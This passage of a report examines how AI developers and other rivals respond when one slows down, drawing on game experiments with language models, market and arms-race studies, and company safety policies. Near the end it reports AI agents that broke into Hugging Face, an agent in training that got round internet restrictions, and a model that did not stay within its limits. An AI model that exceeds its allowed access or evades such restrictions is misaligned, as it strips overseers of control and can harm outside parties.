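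If the effect is real, it supports the third and fourth lines of the six-line chain about slowing down. In the third, a rival that is comfortably ahead takes fewer risks. In the fourth, the developer that slowed is tempted to speed up again. The experiment can't show which response is larger. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

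### Language models in the same race

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that negotiate and plan, and researchers use them as cheap stand-ins for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven models into the same race, each playing against a copy of itself. The models were GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, three versions of Gemini Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Five of the seven are lighter and cheaper than their makers' strongest models.

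Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose the unsafe option at each risk level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
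|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time at 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent. Its overall rate of 33 per cent implies that it also chose safe at 60 per cent. These choices match the equilibria of the two fixed strategies, and the better equilibrium where there are two. The match doesn't show that the model calculated the equilibria. The model also played against a copy of itself, which makes coordination easier than it would be against a real rival.

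The average rate of unsafe play is a poor guide to what a player responds to, which we need to know to judge how a rival would react to a slowdown. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each choice from five facts about the race. For people, the rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people, but the rival's last move carried only 7 per cent of the weight. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe much less often than people, yet the rival's last move carried 51 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano would therefore be a poor stand-in for people in predicting responses to a rival, despite its similar average.

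People's play also varied far more. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A simulation that uses one model for every company could therefore leave out an unusually reckless or cautious rival whose behaviour might decide the result.

A short description of the company's executive can affect how a language model plays more than the rules of the game do. Pham and colleagues gave models one of six descriptions, ranging from very risk-averse to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most risk-averse description to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. Someone simulating an AI race with language models can therefore make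 the companies race or hold back by changing how the executives are described.

It is also unclear how well the models follow the game, and a sensible-looking move is weak evidence that they do. The researchers tested this thoroughly only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent.

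### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two nano models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as companies were added.

Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs in each round also change as the group grows. The companies divide 4 units in proportion to their speed, and each safe company gives up 1 unit. If everyone is safe, each earns 1 unit with two companies, nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. If everyone is unsafe, each earns 2 units with two companies and 0.8 with five. The gain from choosing unsafe when all rivals are safe shrinks slightly, from 1.4 units a round with two companies to about 1.3 with five.

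In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when leading, 30 per cent when in the middle and 33 per cent when last. A fear of falling behind would produce this pattern. When its instructions described a more risk-loving executive, the order reversed, and the leaders were the least safe. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because companies that make unsafe choices move to the front. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85 per cent of the time in every position.

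### How many steps ahead language models reason

People usually take one to three steps of reasoning in laboratory games. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that many games can't be used to test whether language models take more, because different depths of reasoning lead to the same action.

Their example is a division game in which two players each claim part of a pool, and both get what they claimed only if the pool covers both claims. Suppose the pool is 10 computer chips and a level-0 player, who does not reason at all, claims 7. A level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining 3. A level-2 player expects a claim of 3, so it claims 7, the same as level 0. Level 3 claims 3 again, and the claims keep alternating at higher levels. Someone who sees a claim of 7 learns only that the player's level is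 even.

The same problem arises whenever best responses cycle. In the earlier game where a developer wants to race only if its rival holds back, developers at levels 2, 4 and 6 all race, so an observer who sees one race can't tell whether it has thought two steps ahead or six.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different action. In one, five players sit in a ring and each receives the number of units they ask for, from 1 to 20. A player gets 10 more for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, or 3 more for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. Starting from 20, successive best responses are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and then 20 again, so the game can separate levels 0 to 9. The upward jumps also show when a model is merely subtracting 3 each time. Any game with a finite list of actions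 can separate only a limited number of levels, because the chain of best responses must eventually settle on one action or return to an earlier one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro were tested in four games. Sometimes the models were given a description of the opponent's level, and at other times they had to work it out from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models for the least noisy set of past moves.

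| Game | Opponent's level described | Only past moves available |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game (claims on a pool) | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Three of the models could follow chains of up to ten steps fairly reliably when they knew the opponent's level. Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game, mostly because it stopped one step short when the opponent was above level 4. The best responses it worked out along the way were usually correct.

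Inferring an opponent's level of reasoning from its behaviour was much harder in some games. The simulated opponents sometimes chose an option slightly worse than their best. In the demand game, neighbouring claims have almost the same payoff, so even 30 moves show only roughly what the opponent was aiming for. The models also overthought simple opponents, often reasoning several steps too far against one that did not reason about others at all.

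AI companies face the harder version of this task. Rivals don't announce how many steps ahead they think, and each rival's record contains far fewer than 30 comparable decisions. A company that asked a language model to predict a rival's response might get ten steps of flawless reasoning based on a wrong guess about the rival.

Zhang and Sarkar measured only how far models can reason when the task calls for it. They cite a 2024 study by Kader and Lee on how far models reason on their own. Kader and Lee repeated Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games and found that models trained for reasoning took about three steps, while people took fewer than two. In 2025, Liu and colleagues fitted both level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models to language models' choices and found that allowing levels above four did not improve the fit. Both results may partly reflect memorization, since classic games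 and their solutions are common in language models' training text.

### Role-played races between companies and states

The laboratory race offers two moves, but real rivals can also steal, sabotage, negotiate or call in their governments. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the United States, China and technology companies from both countries, racing towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. All teams commit to their actions before seeing what the others chose that turn, and a facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice.

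Some sequences of moves recurred:

- When companies' research was public, they almost always started to race. They told governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves until near the end.
- In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, often through computer networks.
- The bloc that led in AI was often behind in hacking ability. The other side could then steal its research, which sometimes changed the race in the final turn.
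- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games. Many players already knew about AI risk, so ignorance does not explain this well. One reason may be that the choice came at the end of the game, when waiting meant giving up the chance to win. A team that gambled and failed lost little because the game was over anyway, whereas real executives would have to live with the result.

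The attacks by runners-up affect the argument about slowing down. In most models of the race, a company that falls behind can only work faster, work more slowly or stop. If it can also attack, the leader's speed may provoke it to do so, and a slowdown could reduce total risk by making an attack seem less urgent. But a slowdown could also leave more time for theft. None of the 43 games tested these effects by having the leader slow down in some sessions and not in others.

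The findings also depend heavily on the people who ran the games. The three facilitators helped to design Intelligence Rising, judged the results of players' actions and then wrote the study, mainly from memory and notes. They completed standard reports for only 17 of the 43 games and mostly describe frequencies with words such as "often". Some results were partly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then report that governments usually reacted too late. The defections are better evidence because players chose them, although the rules rewarded winning.

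### What a scripted scenario can show

In a scripted scenario, one author decides every side's moves. The six-line chain about slowing down is a short example. A longer script can show that a sequence of responses is possible, given the time, money and chips that each move needs. It can also reveal gaps. For example, if a rival catches up within six months, the author must explain where the rival gets its computing power, and may be unable to.

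Such a script is imagined, so it is not evidence of how real rivals would respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenario analysis as a way to prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. Their best-known example is the oil company Shell, which used scenarios in its planning and came through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. Shell could benefit from being prepared without knowing how likely the crisis was. But whether a slowdown helps or harms overall depends on which responses are likely and how large they are.

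A script becomes more informative when live players take over partway through. Organisers could give forty groups the same scripted opening, have the leading developer slow down in twenty of them, and record what the other teams do next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a type of policy game that varies conditions in this way to see how decisions change. With neutral facilitators and players who have worked in the companies or governments they represent, such a game would show the first few responses to a slowdown, including moves that theorists had not thought to model.

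## Field evidence from markets and arms races

Markets and arms races show how companies and governments respond to rivals when no researcher sets the payoffs. In some markets every price is public, and a few reveal enough about costs for economists to work out what each firm should have done. Arms races leave a poorer record, mostly annual military budgets, but like the AI race, they involve higher stakes and more secrecy.

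### Petrol prices that keep cycling

In many cities, petrol prices follow an *Edgeworth price cycle*, named after the economist Francis Edgeworth. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole worked out the modern theory in 1988, using a game in which two sellers of the same product take turns setting a price.

Suppose two stations buy petrol at 100 cents a litre and change their prices in steps of 2 cents. Drivers buy 1,000 litres per turn, all from the cheaper station.

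1. One station charges 110 cents. The other earns $50 a turn if it matches that price, but $80 if it charges 108 and takes all the customers, so it undercuts.
2. The stations keep undercutting each other until one charges 102.
3. Another cut would leave no profit, and matching 102 earns only $10 a turn. One station jumps to 112 and sells nothing.
4. The rival rises to 110, just below it. The station that jumped first then goes to 108, earns $80, and the undercutting starts again.

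Each station would rather let the other raise its price first, because the one that waits earns $20 and then $100 during the two turns in which its rival sells nothing. In Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium, firms therefore choose at random whether to raise their price or wait when prices are at the bottom.

Prices keep moving in this equilibrium even though each firm's pricing rule is a best response to the other's, so a cycle does not prove that firms reason badly. Maskin and Tirole also found equilibria of the same game in which the price stays constant. An analyst with a complete description of the rivals may therefore still be unable to predict whether they will cycle.

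Noel (2007), in *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, recorded prices at individual petrol stations in Toronto every twelve hours and found large, rapid cycles that were closely synchronised across stations. In cities with such cycles, prices typically jump within a day or two and then fall gradually, and a full cycle takes one to two weeks. In the working-paper version of *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, smaller firms were more likely to start the undercutting and larger firms were more likely to start the price rises. *Price Cycles and Price Leadership in Gasoline Markets*, which covers 110 markets in Ontario in 2007 and 2008, reports the same pattern, with big brands such as Esso and Shell leading the jumps.

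Noel's thesis, *Edgeworth price cycles in retail gasoline markets*, followed prices in 19 Canadian cities for 574 weeks. Prices cycled in some cities, hardly moved in some, and followed costs in others. Noel (2007), in *Edgeworth Price Cycles, Cost-Based Pricing, and Sticky Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, found cycles more often where there were more small firms. But Doyle, Muehlegger and Samphantharak (2009), in *Edgeworth Cycles Revisited*, studied 115 US cities and found that prices were much less likely to cycle in both the most and the least concentrated markets. This suggests that the number of rivals alone is a poor predictor of whether prices will cycle.

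From 2001, a Western Australian law required petrol stations in Perth to set their prices simultaneously and only once a day, which made it possible to test whether the timing of moves matters. Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, found that prices followed Edgeworth cycles both before and under the law. Under the law, the pattern of which firm raised its price first fitted a mixed strategy, as one would expect if each firm was waiting for another to go first. Competition authorities in Australia and Canada have also found retailers explicitly coordinating parts of their cycles, so some of these patterns may reflect agreements instead of independent responses.

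Safety testing at AI companies could follow a similar path. Developers might shorten their tests a little at a time to release before their rivals, until one decides its tests have become inadequate and returns to a long testing period. If rivals then lengthened their own tests to slightly less than that, risk would fall until competition shortened the tests again. The petrol evidence suggests that a large company would be more likely to lengthen its tests first. But a petrol station that raises its price needs its rivals to follow within days, while an AI developer might have to wait months for its rivals to follow.

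### A new market that settled

In November 2005, Britain opened a market for *frequency response*, a service in which power stations make rapid small changes in output to keep the grid's frequency near 50 hertz. Each month, station owners bid a price for the following month. National Grid, the only buyer, published all the bids and how much it had bought from each station.

*Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) follows the bids for six years. Demand and the set of competitors were fairly stable for the first three and a half years, so bids changed during that time mostly because firms were learning about one another and the buyer.

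| Period | Average price per megawatt-hour | Generating units changing their bid each month | Typical size of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from £3.1 to £7.2 | 4 in 10 | £1 to £3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to £4.8 | 3 in 10 | About £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | Stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 | 3 in 10 | About £0.5 |

Bids took three and a half to four years to converge on a point consistent with Nash equilibrium. During the first sixteen months, firms followed one another upwards, and an observer measuring their responses then might have predicted that prices would keep rising. About three-fifths of the early rise later disappeared.

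Drax, the largest supplier, drove much of the early increase. Then two competitors, Seabank and Barking, sharply cut their bids and took a large share of its business. At the end of 2007 Drax raised its bid again for exactly two months, long enough for its rivals to see the increase and copy it. None did, and Drax brought its bid back down. An AI developer could test its rivals' response to a slowdown in the same way, if it could spare two months and if that was long enough for rivals to change their plans.

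Doraszelski and colleagues compared several theories of how the firms chose their bids. While prices were falling, the best predictions came from a model in which firms used a version of fictitious play that gave more weight to rivals' recent bids, and gradually learned how sensitive the buyer was to price. This model clearly beat one in which every firm already played the equilibrium. In the last period, the equilibrium model did about as well as the learning models. None of the models explained the first period well. In that period, some firms experimented, others followed the leader, and others left their bids unchanged for months.

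That first period most resembles a joint slowdown by AI developers, which nobody has experience with. The British market suggests that even correctly calculating the eventual equilibrium would be little help in predicting the first year.

### Estimating how far ahead companies reason

*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) estimated how far ahead Texas power companies reasoned about their rivals' bids. Just before each hour of delivery, an auction matched supply to last-minute changes in demand. The researchers knew each firm's costs, so they could calculate its most profitable bid against the bids its rivals actually made. Only Reliant, the largest seller, earned more than half of the extra profit available from bidding well. The other firms could also have earned millions of dollars a year more with ideal bids than by staying out.

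They explained the gap with a cognitive hierarchy. A level-0 firm supplies what its contracts require, whatever the price. A level-1 firm expects all its rivals to do this, so it thinks it faces little competition and asks for a price well above its costs. A level-2 firm expects some rivals to compete, so it offers more power at a given price. Each higher level offers more than the one below it, in shrinking steps, so the bids never reverse direction.

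The smallest firm in the model had about a 50 per cent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 per cent chance of being at level 1. Larger firms were usually at higher levels. Predictions based on the hierarchy explained 67 per cent of the variation in firms' profits, compared with 49 per cent for a model in which every firm made the best possible bid.

A nuclear generator outage in October and November 2002 allowed a more direct test by removing about 2,300 megawatts of supply. The three largest firms changed their bids to exploit the weaker competition. The three smallest did not, although they did respond when their own costs changed. If small AI companies show a response slope of zero when a large rival slows down, they might likewise have failed to work out what the slowdown means for them, rather than decided to continue.

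In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, a commentary on an early version of the study, Pakes (2017) pointed out that the study relied on detailed, previously untested assumptions, including one about what level-0 firms do. Another possible objection is that the auctions handled only 2 to 5 per cent of the power traded, so a manager who could reason several steps ahead might still have decided that bidding carefully wasn't worth the time. The estimates describe how a firm's trading operation behaved, which depends on its budget and staffing as well as on the intelligence of individuals.

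Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, studied a higher-stakes decision. After a 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, new companies had to decide which cities to enter. If four entered a city that could support one, all four might fail.

The best choice alternates from one level of reasoning to the next, as it did for developers that want to race only if their rivals hold back. Level-0 companies are very likely to enter a market, level-1 companies usually stay out, and higher levels fall in between. Goldfarb and Xiao examined 234 medium-sized markets and estimated that companies reasoned 2.59 steps ahead on average in 1998, well above the 1.5 that Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended for laboratory games. About 27 per cent of companies were at levels 0 or 1, and 12 per cent were at level 5 or above.

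By 2002 the estimated average had risen to 4.35. Many of the new companies had failed by then, and only 42 per cent of those with licences in 1998 had survived independently. Some managers may have learned to think further ahead, but companies run by weak reasoners may also have failed, and the study can't separate the two effects. The 2002 figure is also a less reliable measure of foresight because by then companies could see where their competitors had gone.

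The companies with higher estimated levels in 1998 were more likely to survive, which supports interpreting those levels as depth of reasoning. However, Goldfarb and Xiao infer depth from experienced and better-educated managers' entry into less crowded markets, and they acknowledge that these managers might have had better inside information about competitors' plans. Similarly, an AI executive with good contacts at a rival could appear to reason more deeply than they do.

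### Richardson's model of an arms race

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote down the best-known model of an arms race. Let x be one country's stock of arms or its military spending and y its rival's. A prime marks the rate of change:

x' = k·y − a·x + g

y' = l·x − b·y + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure the restraining effect of cost, which grows with a country's own arms. The terms g and h represent grievances or ambitions, and either term can be negative if goodwill outweighs them. *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* notes that the model treats each country as a single actor and all weapons as one kind.

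If we hold y fixed, the first country stops adjusting when x = (k/a)·y + g/a. Its response slope is therefore k/a, and its rival's is l/b. With a and b positive, the arms race settles if

k·l < a·b

Dividing both sides by a·b gives (k/a)·(l/b) < 1, the same upper limit on the product of the slopes as in the linear model of two developers. That model's lower limit of −1 doesn't apply here, because Richardson's countries adjust continuously and so don't overshoot.

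If k = l = 0.4 and a = b = 0.5, both slopes are 0.8. If one country's grievance then falls by 1 unit, that country eventually holds 5.6 fewer units of arms and its rival holds 4.4 fewer. Restraint by one side lowers the total, and the reduction is largest when the rivalry is close to unstable.

When k·l exceeds a·b, the outcome depends on where the countries start. Richardson added up the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. The total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and each year's increase fitted the line

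increase = 0.73 × (total − £194 million)

Taken literally, the line implies that spending accelerates above £194 million and falls below it, so a 3 per cent cut in 1909 would have turned the arms race into disarmament, even if only one alliance had made it. But the line is based on four yearly increases and has two fitted numbers. Any spending that accelerated for other reasons could produce much the same line.

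### Why estimates of real arms races disagree

Later researchers, with longer records and better statistics, still often failed to find stable reactions. Results for the United States and the Soviet Union depend heavily on how the analyst sets up the equations. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, summed up Soviet policy as "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". If he was right, Soviet spending depended little on whether American spending rose or fell, even though the two countries were rivals.

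Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, report that intensive research with standard regressions has found little evidence of a Richardson-style race between Greece and Turkey. The two countries look like an ideal case for such a race because they are neighbours with a long-running dispute. Instead of a standard regression, the paper uses a repeated game in which each country devotes either a high or a low share of its income to defence. This allows for abrupt switches between high and low spending, which a regression with a constant slope would blur.

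India and Pakistan provide some of the most consistent evidence for the kind of reactions Richardson described. But the apparent arms race disappeared when Ido Oren tried an alternative approach in 1994, based on how hostile the two countries were towards each other.

Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, discuss several reasons such estimates are fragile. One is *identification*, the problem of telling which country is responding to which. Suppose two countries ignore each other but both fear a third. Each spends 100 in calm years and 110 in tense ones. A simple regression of one budget on the other gives a slope of exactly 1, although the true response is zero. To measure a response, we need something that changes one side's behaviour without directly affecting the other's.

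The nuclear outage in Texas provided close to ideal evidence of how rivals respond, because it changed the competition without changing the other firms' costs. Slowdowns in AI rarely have a cause that directly affects only one developer. If a dangerous result in one laboratory frightens the whole industry, several developers may slow down for the same reason. An analyst could mistake this for rivals matching the first company's slowdown and overestimate what a unilateral pause would achieve. A delay caused by a fire at one company's data centre would be better evidence of rivals' responses, even though it would have nothing to do with safety.

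If a country learns of its rival's plans and responds before the new weapons appear, a researcher who looks for a response a year later will miss it. Budgets may also be the wrong measure, since a country can respond to new missiles with cheaper countermeasures. And the coefficients may change when a government falls or an alliance forms, so a long record may mix several rivalries.

An average over different rivalries can also hide strong responses. If half of a group of countries match a rival's cuts with a slope of 0.5 and the other half exploit them with a slope of −0.5, the average slope is zero. Someone who knew only the average would conclude that restraint has no effect on rivals, which would be wrong for every country in the group.

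### When firmness provokes and when it restrains

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why the direction of the response can differ by contrasting two models that lead to opposite policies.

In the *spiral model*, both sides mainly want security. One arms to protect itself, the other takes this as a sign of hostility and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack is similar but faster. In the spiral model, firmness makes the rival more dangerous, and a concession can calm it. People who reason this way are often thinking of the years before 1914.

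In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to expand and watches for weakness. A concession persuades it that further demands will succeed, whereas firmness makes it hold back. The standard example is the attempt to satisfy Hitler at Munich in 1938.

Building more arms therefore has opposite effects on a rival in the two models. In the terms used for AI developers, the rival's response slope is positive in a spiral and negative under deterrence. Jervis saw that Cold War supporters of the two models disagreed less about how states behave in general than about what the Soviet Union wanted. A person could believe both theories and apply each to a different rival.

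The rival's reaction may not settle which theory applies, because people interpret it through the theory they already hold. If the rival arms after we do, a believer in spirals thinks we frightened it, while a believer in deterrence thinks it had always planned to arm and that we should have started sooner. If it responds to our restraint with a small arms cut, the believer in spirals sees goodwill and the believer in deterrence sees a trick to gain time.

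A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how sure an AI developer would need to be of a rival's aims before slowing down. Suppose the developer commits to doing one unit less frontier work, and a unit of the rival's work is three times as risky as a unit of its own. If the rival mainly fears falling behind, it cuts its work by 0.5 units, so total risk falls by 2.5. If the rival wants to dominate, it adds 0.8 units, so total risk rises by 1.4. Slowing lowers expected risk as long as the chance that the rival mainly fears falling behind is above 36 per cent.

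In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that a state can escape some of this uncertainty when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A country that wants only security can then build fortifications instead of tanks, which reveals something about its aims. AI developers could send a similar signal by protecting models from theft or testing them for danger. The signal is weaker if the same research also makes the models more capable, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it does.

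### Fewer moves and less to see

Firms in markets learn through repetition. Toronto's petrol stations could change prices many times in a week, and the British power stations needed 42 to 48 monthly rounds before their bids settled. If an AI developer makes a comparable decision once every three months, the same number of rounds would take 10½ to 12 years. The technology, the competitors and the rules would all have changed by then, whereas demand for frequency response barely changed while the power stations' bids were settling.

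Repetition also does not guarantee learning. The Texas firms had taken part in 8,760 hourly auctions before the study began, and the small ones still made much the same mistakes in the second year as in the first. The information they needed was public, but they had few staff to study it. Large AI developers have the money to analyse their rivals, so this obstacle should matter less to them.

Much of the information about how AI developers respond to their rivals is secret. National Grid published every bid and every quantity sold, and drivers can read a petrol price from the road, but nobody publishes a list of the safety tests that an AI developer skipped. The record of AI development is therefore more like that of military spending than that of petrol prices, and researchers have drawn few firm conclusions about arms races from decades of military spending data.

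Of the markets, the telephone industry most resembles the AI race. Its companies committed large sums before they could see what competitors would do, and most had only one chance to choose which cities to enter first. Estimated depth of reasoning across the industry rose only after a wave of failures. Investors and employees bore most of the losses from those failures, and the surviving companies carried on. An AI developer that lost control of its model might harm its rivals and everyone else, so the AI industry can't count on failures to leave wiser survivors.

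## What AI companies and governments have done when a rival moved

Between August and December 2026, two of the leading AI developers paused or postponed parts of their work, and outsiders could watch what the other developers did next. The governments of the United States and China have been responding to each other's controls on chips and minerals since 2022. In each case, a rival could match the move, ignore it or exploit it. Some companies have also said in advance how they would respond.

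### Response rules in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that its most capable models need. Under an April 2025 update, OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

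The rule gives safeguards a positive response slope, since OpenAI may weaken its own when a rival's are weaker. The last condition limits this by requiring OpenAI's to stay stronger than the rival's. Suppose every developer tests its models for ten weeks and follows the rule, except one that cuts its tests to four. The others may shorten their tests towards four weeks but must stay above it, so they can't undercut that developer as petrol stations undercut one another. How far standards fall then depends on the one developer that ignores the rule.

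The clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its GPT-6 Astra model had neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing, and OpenAI adopted it without waiting for its rivals.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made the strictest promises conditional on competitors. Anthropic justifies this in the July 2026 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections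 would set the pace". This is the second line of the six-line chain, adopted as company policy. Anthropic adds that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, so the change rests on a prediction about rivals rather than on anything they had done.

The policy now covers three situations:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
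| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the first situation, the promise to delay holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it no longer binds Anthropic if a rival catches up. The first two rows apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

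The commitments in the table do not require Anthropic to delay if several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation that most of the argument about slowing concerns. Amodei thinks the leading companies are usually close together, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commitments also do not require a delay if Anthropic lacks clear or strong evidence about its competitors. In a clarification of April 2026, Anthropic (2026) noted that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

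If every developer adopted only the second row, each would wait for strong evidence about all the others, so they could all stay careless.

### What executives said they would do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and Amodei's reply that he would prefer that as well. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get.

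In September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which proposed a three-step plan that he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

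Rivals replied quickly. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh add that Hassabis voiced support, and they mention the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing.

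Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was the only one of these four executives to disagree with Amodei, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He was also the only one to point to a delay of his own. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

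A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until the others slow down, so companies that would never keep the promise can make it too. Suppose half of all companies would match a slowdown. If 90 per cent of those companies make the promise, and 80 per cent of the others also make it, hearing a company promise raises the chance that it is sincere only from 50 to 53 per cent.

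Agreeing to common rules may also be good for business. Fudenberg and Koh report that some critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, after Amodei's second essay. In his view, rules that only companies with armies of lawyers can meet would let the incumbents shut out everyone else. A chief executive might therefore endorse common rules whether or not the company would slow down for a rival.

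Amodei's own evidence that rivals respond comes from recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The response slope here is positive because companies compete for staff. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic could therefore improve its rivals' practices while also pushing them to move too fast.

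Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor bargain if even the best practices are far from adequate. He also worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts good staff. Companies can also copy the practices that are easy to adopt or visible and ignore the rest. The spread of a hiring practice is weak evidence about whether rivals would give up six weeks of training.

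### Pauses and releases from August to December 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed a July attack in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that for two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model did not reliably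 stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) discusses both pausing internal training and holding back this model.

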